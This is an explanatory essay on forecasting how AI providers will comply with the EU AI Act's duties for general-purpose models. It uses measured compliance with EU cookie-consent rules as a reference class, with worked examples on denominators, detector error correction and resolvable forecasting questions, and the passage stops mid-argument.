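# Forecasting compliance with AI law from the record of digital regulation

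## What the EU AI Act asks of general-purpose model providers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies use to build products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first proposal in April 2021 without this chapter. Legislators added it after OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached a reported 100 million users within two months, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

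The chapter binds providers, meaning the companies or bodies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. There is little direct evidence of how many will comply, because the duties have applied only since August 2025 and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. EU laws on data protection, cookies and online platforms are older, and researchers and regulators have counted how many firms obey them. A forecaster can use those counts as a starting point, but first needs to know what each duty in the chapter requires, because a company can meet some duties and miss others.

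### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly, so the Commission uses training compute as a stand-in. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by present standards, typically takes about that much compute. The Commission allows exceptions, so a model can meet these criteria without counting as general-purpose, or count without meeting them. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These criteria come from guidelines that are not binding, since only the Court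 of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Systemic-risk models are the general-purpose models that the Act treats as capable of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below 10^25. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting does not delay them. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current,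 subject to the protection of trade secrets. Forecasters could use this list as the denominator when calculating compliance rates.

### The duties

*Article 53* of the European Commission's text sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Besides notification, providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, the frontier-risk duties: evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reporting and security. These are in *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website. The table also shows who sees the result of each duty, because that largely determines who can check compliance.

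| Duty | Provision | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53(1)(a) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream developers | Article 53(1)(b) | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | All providers | The Commission, on request |
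| Training-data summary | Article 53(1)(d) | All providers | The public |
| Notification | Article 52(1) | Systemic-risk models | The Commission |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a) | Systemic-risk models | The Commission, on request |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Article 55(1)(b) | Systemic-risk models | The Commission, on request |
| Serious-incident reporting | Article 55(1)(c) | Systemic-risk models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
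| Cybersecurity of the model and its infrastructure | Article 55(1)(d) | Systemic-risk models | The Commission, on request |

Providers keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. According to IAPP, this includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design choices in training, the origin and filtering of the data, the compute used and the energy consumed. For a systemic-risk model, the provider adds its evaluation methods and results and describes any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers who build on the model receive a shorter set of facts, enough to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.

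The copyright duty requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining. Article 53 does not require providers to publish this policy, but it does require them to publish the training-data summary, a "sufficiently detailed" account of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. An outsider can check whether the summary exists on a given day, but people outside the Commission cannot make the same check for most of the duties in the table.

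Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to produce the technical documentation or the downstream information. They must still produce the copyright policy and the summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The same open-source exemption applies to this requirement.

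The wording of the frontier-risk duties is open to interpretation. Providers must carry out evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", maintain "adequate" cybersecurity, and report incidents "without undue delay". Two competent lawyers could read the same safety report and disagree about whether it meets Article 55, though they would rarely disagree about whether a summary is missing.

### When they apply

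The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers must comply from the start for any model they first place on the market after that date. *Article 111*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. Anyone measuring compliance before the 2027 deadline has to sort models by release date, because a provider with no training-data summary for an older model in December 2026 is not breaking any rule.

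The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force a few days earlier. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

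### What the AI Office can do

In a notice on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice". The AI Office held these dialogues throughout the first year and intends to continue them. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Four articles of the Commission's consolidated text set out those powers. Under Article 91, the Commission may send a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. In it, the Commission states the legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline and warns of the fines for a false or incomplete reply. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

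*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can hire outside experts to help. Capacity is a practical limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

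*Article 93* also empowers the Commission to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request steps to repair a missing summary or copyright policy as soon as it considers them necessary. For the frontier-risk duties, however, it can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer commitments during talks, and if the Commission makes them binding, it may close the matter.

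Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the ceiling only for companies with turnover below €500 million; a provider with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act's relevant provisions, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation.

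Article 101 also required the Commission to adopt rules of procedure for these fines, which it did in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. It defines the right of access broadly. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

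The ordinary route is slower. The Commission sends the provider preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can inspect the file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from its end. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings can extend it further. The Commission could therefore fine a provider in 2031 for something it did in late 2026, or in 2036 if the period restarts.

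### The Code of Practice

Most large providers show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for the model documentation, and the Copyright chapter gives practical steps for the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is the only one that addresses the frontier-risk duties, and it sets out how to manage the risks of the most advanced models.

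The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code creates no new binding obligations, and that a company owes the same duties whether or not it signs. Signing affects how a company can demonstrate compliance. A signatory may rely on the Code, while a non-signatory must show "alternative adequate means", which the European Commission then assesses. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission also expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. Following the Code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, which Articles 53 and 55 reserve for compliance with harmonised European standards.

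Signing has two other advantages. Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. And until the enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then can't use the Code to help prove compliance in the areas covered by the others, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

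The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta is the main company to have openly refused. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and it is still not on the list. The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing, although absence from a list is weaker evidence than a public refusal. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, so the count has changed. The figure of more than 180 organisations that also circulates refers to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

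A signature is a promise about method, and a forecaster who counted signatories as compliant would be assuming the answer.

### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting rate. Suppose a city orders its 200 restaurants to display a list of allergens by 1 March, and someone wants to know how many will. It is usually better to start with an earlier order of the same kind than with a study of each kitchen and its owner. If the city once required the same restaurants to display their hygiene grades, and 60% had done so by the deadline, the forecaster starts at 60%. The forecaster then adjusts down because an allergen list takes more work than a printed grade, and up if the city has since hired more inspectors. The numbers are invented, but real forecasts follow the same order. The choice of class matters a lot, because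 starting from an order to install smoke detectors, with 85% compliance, would have produced a higher forecast.

The same restaurants show why a compliance rate and a fine rate are different quantities. If 60% comply, 80 restaurants are in breach. Inspectors visit a random fifth of all 200, find 16 of the offenders and fine two. The fine rate is then 1% of restaurants, and anyone who took the other 99% for compliant would be wrong by 39 percentage points. In general:

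share fined = share in breach × share of breaches found × share of found breaches that end in a fine

Very different cities can have the same fine rate. If 90% of restaurants complied, and inspectors visited every restaurant and fined two of the 20 offenders, the fine rate would again be 1%.

Under the AI Act the second and third terms may both be small, because much of the evidence of a breach is in documents that only the Commission can demand, and the AI Office prefers dialogue to formal action. A provider with flawless documentation can still be fined for refusing access to its model. If the Commission has fined nobody by the end of 2027, compliance could be nearly full or breaches could be widespread.

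## Writing a compliance question that can be settled

The question "Will AI companies comply with the EU AI Act?" is too vague to have an answer. One forecaster could say 80% and another 20%, and both could be right, because the first is predicting whether the big providers will publish a document and the second whether every provider will do its safety work well. Before collecting past compliance rates, a forecaster has to decide what counts as compliance, whose compliance counts, when it will be judged, and by whom.

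### Formal compliance, substantive compliance and outcomes

Formal compliance means that the required document, notice or button exists. Substantive compliance means that its content meets the legal requirements. Neither guarantees the outcome legislators intended.

Whether a company has complied with the training-data summary requirement can depend on the test used. The summary must be public and "sufficiently detailed". According to the European Commission's FAQ, its purpose is to let people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law. Suppose a company posts a completed template that describes its data only as "content from the public web". The company would pass a formal test of whether the summary exists, but a reviewer checking for sufficient detail would fail it. A photographer who wants to know whether the company trained on their pictures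 would learn nothing, and might learn little even from a good summary, because a list of datasets and websites does not show which pictures the company took from them.

Complaints about the Act already concern whether disclosures are adequate, as well as whether they exist. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes disclosures that remain vague. Researchers who study cookie banners face the same problem, since a website can show a reject button and still track visitors who click it.

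Outcomes are a particularly poor measure of compliance with the frontier-risk duties. A provider may go years without a serious incident despite never evaluating its model, or have one in its first month despite being careful.

### Whose compliance, and on what day

Suppose only three companies offer general-purpose models. Company A has ten models and has published summaries for nine. Company B has one model, with a summary. Company C has one model and no summary. Ten of the 12 models have a summary, so compliance by model is 83%. Only Company B has a summary for every model it offers, so compliance by provider is 33%, or 67% if one summary per provider is enough. If Company A has 90% of the users and the others have 5% each, the provider rate weighted by users is 5% when every model needs a summary.

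All of these figures are correct. A rate by provider suits a regulator that has to contact each company, and a rate weighted by users suits someone who wants to know how much of the public the law protects. Compliance can also be counted by duty. A company that meets eight of nine duties scores 89% on a checklist but zero on a question about full compliance. Since the duties differ so much in cost and visibility, it is better to ask about each one separately.

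The denominator needs as much care, because summaries for models from before August 2025 are not due until August 2027. If 30 models are on sale, 12 of them older, and nine of the newer ones have summaries, then 50% of the models that need a summary now have one, compared with 30% of all models.

A convenient list can also leave companies out. The Commission announced on 1 September 2026 that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Code of Practice has 21 full signatories, so at least ten of the recipients have not fully signed it. Companies can also choose to leave the denominator. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, note that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.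 If a provider that would have broken the rules stays away, the compliance rate rises even though the remaining companies behave as before. The simplest protection is to fix a list of companies when the question opens and decide in advance how to count those that leave.

The question should also name a day, such as 1 September 2027. If the wording is "by the end of 2027", a company that complies for only one week in March still counts as compliant.

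Who should settle a compliance question depends on the duty. Anyone can check whether a public summary exists, and two trained readers can grade its content. Outsiders see little of the evidence on the frontier-risk duties, and the AI Office has sole authority to enforce them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A question about those duties must therefore rely either on an official decision, which may come years after the conduct, or on outsiders' grading of whatever the provider has published.

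### How measurements go wrong

Automated tools miss breaches. A program that searches websites for cookie banners may not recognise an unusual design, and it cannot read a company's internal risk assessment. Online "compliance checkers" for the AI Act are also limited because most of them work only from what the user enters. Tao and colleagues ran six scenarios, one of them a company selling access to a general-purpose model, through eight questionnaire-based checkers. The 48 reports often used uncertain language and repeated the legal duty instead of giving the user a next step. The 12 checkers in the study covered risk classification better than cybersecurity and robustness. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create "a false sense of compliance".

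That false sense carries over into surveys, because a compliance officer who has used a poor checker can report in good faith that the company complies. Surveys also overstate compliance if compliant companies are more likely to reply. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies comply, and half of the compliant ones answer a survey but only a fifth of the others do. There would be 200 replies from compliant companies and 120 from the rest, so the survey would show 62.5% compliance when the true figure is 40%, even if everyone told the truth.

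Sampling popular firms is another common source of error. Tao and colleagues began with 45 checkers and kept 12, partly based on popularity. That is reasonable for a study of the tools people use, but it doesn't give a rate for the whole market. Well-known companies have more lawyers and attract more complaints, so their compliance rate is often higher than that of other firms. It can also be lower, since a large advertising-funded website has more to lose from an honest cookie banner than a local bakery does.

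Trackers of public documents tend to make companies look less compliant than they are. A volunteer who finds no training-data summary may have missed one on a model's download page or in a legal annex. Fixing the search procedure in advance and asking the company before recording a document as missing help prevent this error. But a company may publish the summary only because somebody asked, so the tracker should count it only if it was already online on the chosen day.

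### Correcting for an imperfect tool

If researchers know how often a tool errs, they can correct the rate it produces. They need two numbers, which they get by checking a sample by hand. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that it correctly leaves alone. The tool's flags are a mixture of real breaches and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

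Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a tool scans 1,000 websites and flags 380, an observed breach rate of 38%. Hand checks show a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Then:

true rate = (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60

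So 600 websites are in breach. The tool correctly flagged 360 of them and wrongly flagged 20 of the 400 compliant ones, which puts the headline compliance rate at 62% when the true rate is 40%.

The same formula corrects for a tracker that overlooks documents. If the tracker finds no summary for 60% of models, never records a summary that does not exist (sensitivity 100%), and finds 80% of the summaries that exist (specificity 80%), the true share of models without a summary is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%.

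The correction divides by 0.55, which nearly doubles the margin of error, from 3 percentage points either way to about 5.5, not counting any uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity estimates. Those two estimates may also not hold for other kinds of website. If the tool in the example had flagged only 3% of websites, the formula would have returned a negative rate, a sign that the specificity estimate was too low or that the result was due to chance. No such formula can correct for a sample that left out the wrong companies. With some 30 providers to check, as under the AI Act, people should check every case by hand.

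### When legislators change the law first

The Digital Omnibus shows how a well-worded question can still fail when the law's deadlines change. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster had asked what share of companies selling AI recruitment software would have the required risk-management system on 2 August 2026, when the Act's high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission had proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, but talks with Parliament and the Council ended without agreement on 28 April 2026. As late as 30 June, Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, warned that the original date would stand unless legislators formally adopted the change before 2 August. Forkast reports that the EU published the amendment on 24 July and that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software,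 to 2 December 2027, and the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The duty had not begun by 2 August 2026, so nobody was in breach of it. One judge might have scored the question as 100% compliance, another might have counted the companies that were ready anyway, and a third might have cancelled the question.

The rule for handling a delay changes the forecast as well as the result. Suppose the yes-or-no question is whether a given company will have the system in place as the law requires on that date. A forecaster sees a 30% chance of delay and a 70% chance of compliance if there is no delay. The forecast is then 70% if a delay cancels the question, and 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if a delay counts as No.

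If the law is delayed, cancelling the question is cleaner than moving it to the new date, because a delay can also change which systems the law covers. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the high-risk rules are not retroactive, so systems that reach the market before the new date could stay outside them permanently. A question moved to December 2027 would therefore measure compliance across a different set of systems. A separate question can cover the chance of a delay.

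### One vague question, three precise ones

The question at the start of this section could become:

1. On 1 September 2027, what share of the providers on the attached list will have a public training-data summary, on the AI Office's template, for every general-purpose model they then offer in the EU? Two people search by a fixed procedure, and a summary counts only if it was online that day.
2. Of the summaries they find, what share will be sufficiently detailed in every required field? Two lawyers grade each summary separately and a colleague settles disagreements. For models from before August 2025, a justified gap counts as complete if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.
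3. Will the Commission announce by 31 December 2028 that it has fined a provider under Article 101 for breaching Article 55, which contains the frontier-risk duties? The Commission's own announcement settles the answer.

All three questions have the same amendment rule. If an amendment in force by the resolution date repeals the duty or postpones it beyond that date, the question is void. If an amendment changes the content of the duty but not its date, the judges apply the text in force on the resolution date. Proposals and political agreements have no effect until they become law.

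The question about fines is still worth asking, even though a No would be weak evidence about compliance. A Yes would be informative, and outsiders can settle few other questions about Article 55.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where Yes is 1 and No is 0. For a forecast of 70%:

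If it happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09  
If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and forecasters average their scores over many questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but saying 100% would raise that to 0.30. A forecaster can score a question about a share by splitting it into yes-or-no questions about thresholds, such as whether more than half of providers will have a summary.

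### The public questions

Public forecasting sites have asked about the Act, but mainly about what officials would do. On Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked about the content of the law. It resolved Yes, with the community forecast at 99%. Another Metaculus question (2025) asked whether the Commission would designate any general-purpose model as a systemic risk before the end of 2025. It stood at 35%, with 85 forecasters, including bots, when it closed on 19 November 2025. The word "designate" is difficult because models could have entered the systemic-risk category through the compute threshold without the Commission designating any.

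The question closest to enforcement is on Manifold, a prediction market, and asks whether a frontier AI lab will face enforcement action under the Act in 2026. On 9 May 2026, three months before the AI Office gained its powers, the price was 63%, with 11 traders betting play money. The criteria require a publicly announced action against a provider of a systemic-risk model. A fine, a binding order, a formal investigation or "a formal Request for Information" would count.

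The question is far easier to satisfy than its title suggests if requests for information count. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On a plain reading, that is enough for a Yes. A trader could still argue that the August requests were not formal because they were titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler calls them formal.

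The scope is unclear too. When a trader asked which Chinese developers would count, someone replied on the page that Alibaba and DeepSeek would, as would any company whose model the AI Office classifies as general-purpose. That is a much wider group than the systemic-risk providers in the criteria.

A question about whether a company is under "investigation" would also need to define the word. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic in October, before any formal proceedings. In early December the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A better question would ask whether the Commission has announced the opening of proceedings under its July 2026 implementing regulation, which is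 a definite legal step. Even then, the deadline could decide the result. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings might open that month but that the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the question's deadline were 31 December, a delay of a few weeks would change the answer from Yes to No even if neither company had changed its behaviour.

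## Cookie consent: measured rates and what raised them

Cookie banners are a useful first reference class because anyone with a browser can check them and researchers have measured them repeatedly. Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores or reads anything on their device that the service does not strictly need, including cookies that track people for advertising. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and requires a clear positive act of consent, so scrolling or leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not enough. Regulators also hold that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

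### What researchers counted

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019. These were the sites where their program could read a banner from one of five leading consent-management platforms, the companies that supply ready-made banners. A banner passed if visitors had to actively consent, if refusing took no more clicks than accepting, and if the optional boxes started empty. Only 80 (11.8%) passed. About a third of the websites counted scrolling, closing the banner or simply visiting the page as consent, and half had no button for rejecting everything.

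The 11.8% is an upper bound on compliance, because the researchers did not check whether the banner's information was adequate or whether the website obeyed the visitor's answer. The figure is best taken from the original paper, since two other sources misreport it. MIT CSAIL's *Most websites don't follow European cookie consent laws* gives it as a share of all 10,000 websites. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the share of banners with accept and reject buttons on the first page, which is 12.6% in the original.

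Websites that comply get consent less often. Nouwens and colleagues also had 40 people in the United States browse as usual while a browser extension showed them different consent banners. Removing the reject button from the first page raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Most participants were students, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to the public, but the effect helps explain why so many banners had no such button.

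Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, also checked what websites did after the visitor answered the cookie banner. Their crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, used machine learning to find the banner, click its options and classify the cookies that followed. From a list of 97,090 websites popular in the EU and the UK, it visited 85,443 and detected at least one likely breach on 72.2% of them. Of the 16,231 websites with a reject button, 65.4% set analytics or advertising cookies even after the crawler clicked it. This study is also misquoted in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), which gives the share with at least one breach as 90.2%.

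Most of the websites without a detected breach had no cookies that required consent. Every breach on the researchers' list involves analytics or advertising cookies, and the crawler found none of these on about 20,600 websites. Without those websites, the share with at least one breach rises to about 95%.

The same counts show a large gap between formal and substantive compliance. Of the 48,843 websites with a banner, 33% had a reject button, but only about 11% had one that stopped the cookies. Popular websites were more likely to have a banner but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among websites that set these cookies, 24% of those in their country's top 1,000 had no banner, compared with 56% in the least popular group. Where there was a reject button, 70% of the top websites ignored a refusal, compared with 57% of the least popular.

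Both studies measured compliance at a single point in time. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the trend by replaying archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. They combined two web archives, because one alone often lacked the files that load a banner, and ran an extended version of Bouhoula and colleagues' crawler. Among the 2,479 websites that showed a banner throughout, the number offering a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) in 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in 2024, growing fastest in 2022 and 2024.

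### Why the rates differ

Grossman and colleagues labelled screenshots of banners by hand in December 2024, which provides a check on the crawlers. The table compares the studies on one feature, the reject button.

| Study | Banners | Where the button had to be | Method | Share with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | UK, 2019, five platforms | No more clicks away than "accept" | Program reading the banner's code | 12.6% |
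| Nouwens and colleagues | Same | Anywhere in the banner | Same | 49.9% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | EU and UK, website list from 2023 | Anywhere the crawler reached | Machine-learning crawler | 33% |
| Dimova and colleagues | 30 countries, 2024, websites with a banner since 2018 | Anywhere in the banner | Similar crawler on archived pages | 31% |
| Grossman and colleagues | EU and UK, 2024 | First page | People reading screenshots | 61% |

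Changing only the definition of compliance changes the result for the 2019 banners from 13% to 50%. Regulators do not fully agree on the definition either. Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidance under which a visitor's first positive action on a website may only be to give consent, while the French authority wants the accept and refuse buttons on the same level.

The measured rate can depend even more on what the detector examines. An earlier team had found that 5% of websites in an advertising-industry consent scheme ignored a refusal. When Bouhoula and colleagues tested websites in the same scheme, they found that 82% did. The earlier team had read each website's record of the visitor's choice, whereas Bouhoula and colleagues examined the cookies the website set, so they could detect websites that recorded a refusal correctly but tracked the visitor anyway.

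The gap between 31% and 61% in late 2024 is harder to explain, especially as the higher figure uses the stricter definition. The visitor's location probably matters less than other causes. The archives captured pages from the United States, where some European websites show a weaker banner or none, but when Grossman and colleagues also visited EU and UK websites from New York, the share fell only from 60.6% to 57.6%. Dimova and colleagues' method caught 53% of the banners they found by hand, and the banners it missed may differ from those it caught. Their sample also consists of websites that already had a banner in 2018, some of which may never have replaced it. Their figures are therefore more reliable for the change over time than for the level.

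Correcting for the crawler's detection errors cannot close the gap. Dimova and colleagues report a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 65.2% for detecting missing buttons on live websites, but the 30.66% figure is based on buttons the crawler found on archived websites. The correction also requires the crawler's specificity, which is different from its precision.

Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 live websites by hand, which allows a rough correction of their crawler's results. The crawler detected 107 of the 164 missing reject buttons and wrongly flagged ten of the other 336 websites. It flagged a missing button on 22% of all the websites it visited, and correcting for both kinds of error raises that share to about 31%.

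### What moved the rates

Time alone may do little to raise compliance. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of the EU's earlier cookie rules, which found that 49% of websites set cookies before getting consent and that the share in breach stayed constant over four years.

A clear court ruling seems to have raised compliance much more. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held in Planet49 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Nouwens and colleagues had found pre-ticked options on 56% of the banners they sampled that September. Grossman and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found them on 1.9%, and their own figure for EU and UK websites in 2024 is 1.3%. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The ruling left little room for interpretation, and a website could obey it by changing a default setting. By contrast, no court has yet said how detailed the AI Act's training-data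 summary must be.

In the best-known enforcement action, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million on 31 December 2021 because its banner had an accept button but no equally simple way to refuse. It fined Facebook for the same reason. According to Dimova and colleagues, 16% more French websites offered a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% did by September. Google announced in April that it would redesign its banner, and it made the change across the EU, not only in France.

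The timing fits, especially since no similar rise followed the CNIL's 2020 recommendation on cookies or the end of its grace period in March 2021. But the French result rests on 81 websites, and reject buttons were spreading elsewhere in the same year, when campaigners were also filing complaints across Europe. One of the paper's five authors also works at the CNIL, so an independent replication would be useful.

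Dimova and colleagues also compared 23 countries. Those with more enforcement cases about cookies tended to have more banners with a reject option (r = 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was stronger between reject options and whether a country's authority had published guidance on banners (r = 0.62). Both figures are imprecise because the sample has so few countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.71 for cases and from 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance.

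Neither correlation proves that the regulator caused the difference. A country where people care about privacy may have both an active authority and careful websites. The case counts are also raw totals, so a large country can have a high count because it has more websites to investigate. Spain had 74 cases and Denmark 15, but 61% of Danish banners had a reject option in 2024, compared with 43% of Spanish ones. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded case and no guidance of its own, perhaps because decisions elsewhere had changed the banners that Slovak websites used.

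The order of events weakens the guidance figure in particular. Austria had the third-highest average from 2018 to 2024, but its authority published guidance only in 2023, so most of that average comes from years before the guidance existed. France also gives reason to doubt the effect of guidance, because its websites changed after the fines and not after the recommendation. For a forecast about the AI Act, the French sequence is better evidence than either correlation, though it is a single case.

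### Two campaigns that contacted websites directly

National averages combine websites that regulators have contacted and websites they have not. Two campaigns make it possible to separate these groups. The unprompted rate is the share of websites that comply before anyone contacts them, and the correction rate is the share of the initially non-compliant websites that comply after contact.

In May 2021 noyb, a privacy campaign group, wrote to the owners of some 500 websites that used banners from the platform OneTrust, warning them before it filed formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the websites had fixed their problems by August, but that figure may be too high. According to a noyb announcement in their reference list, the group filed 422 formal complaints after the warnings. If it complained about every website that still fell short, only about 80 of the 500, or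 16%, had fixed everything. The 42% could then include websites that fixed one fault and left another.

In archived pages, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, after a second wave of complaints. Some of that increase would probably have happened without the complaints, because banners from other suppliers were also improving.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had more power to back up its letters. In an earlier round, the ICO wrote to 53 of the country's 100 most popular websites, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In January the ICO (2025) extended the work to the top 1,000. It had by then assessed the first 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them. It tested whether a website set advertising cookies before the visitor chose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting,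 and whether the website set advertising cookies without consent.

By December, the ICO (2025) reported, 415 websites had passed without any intervention and 564 had passed after first failing and hearing from the regulator. Another 21 were still failing. The ICO sent letters, opened investigations where the letters did not work, and in 17 cases issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that an order may follow. The two rates are:

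unprompted rate = 415 / 1,000 = 41.5%  
correction rate = 564 / (564 + 21) = 564 / 585 = 96.4%

They combine into a general formula for the compliance rate after a campaign:

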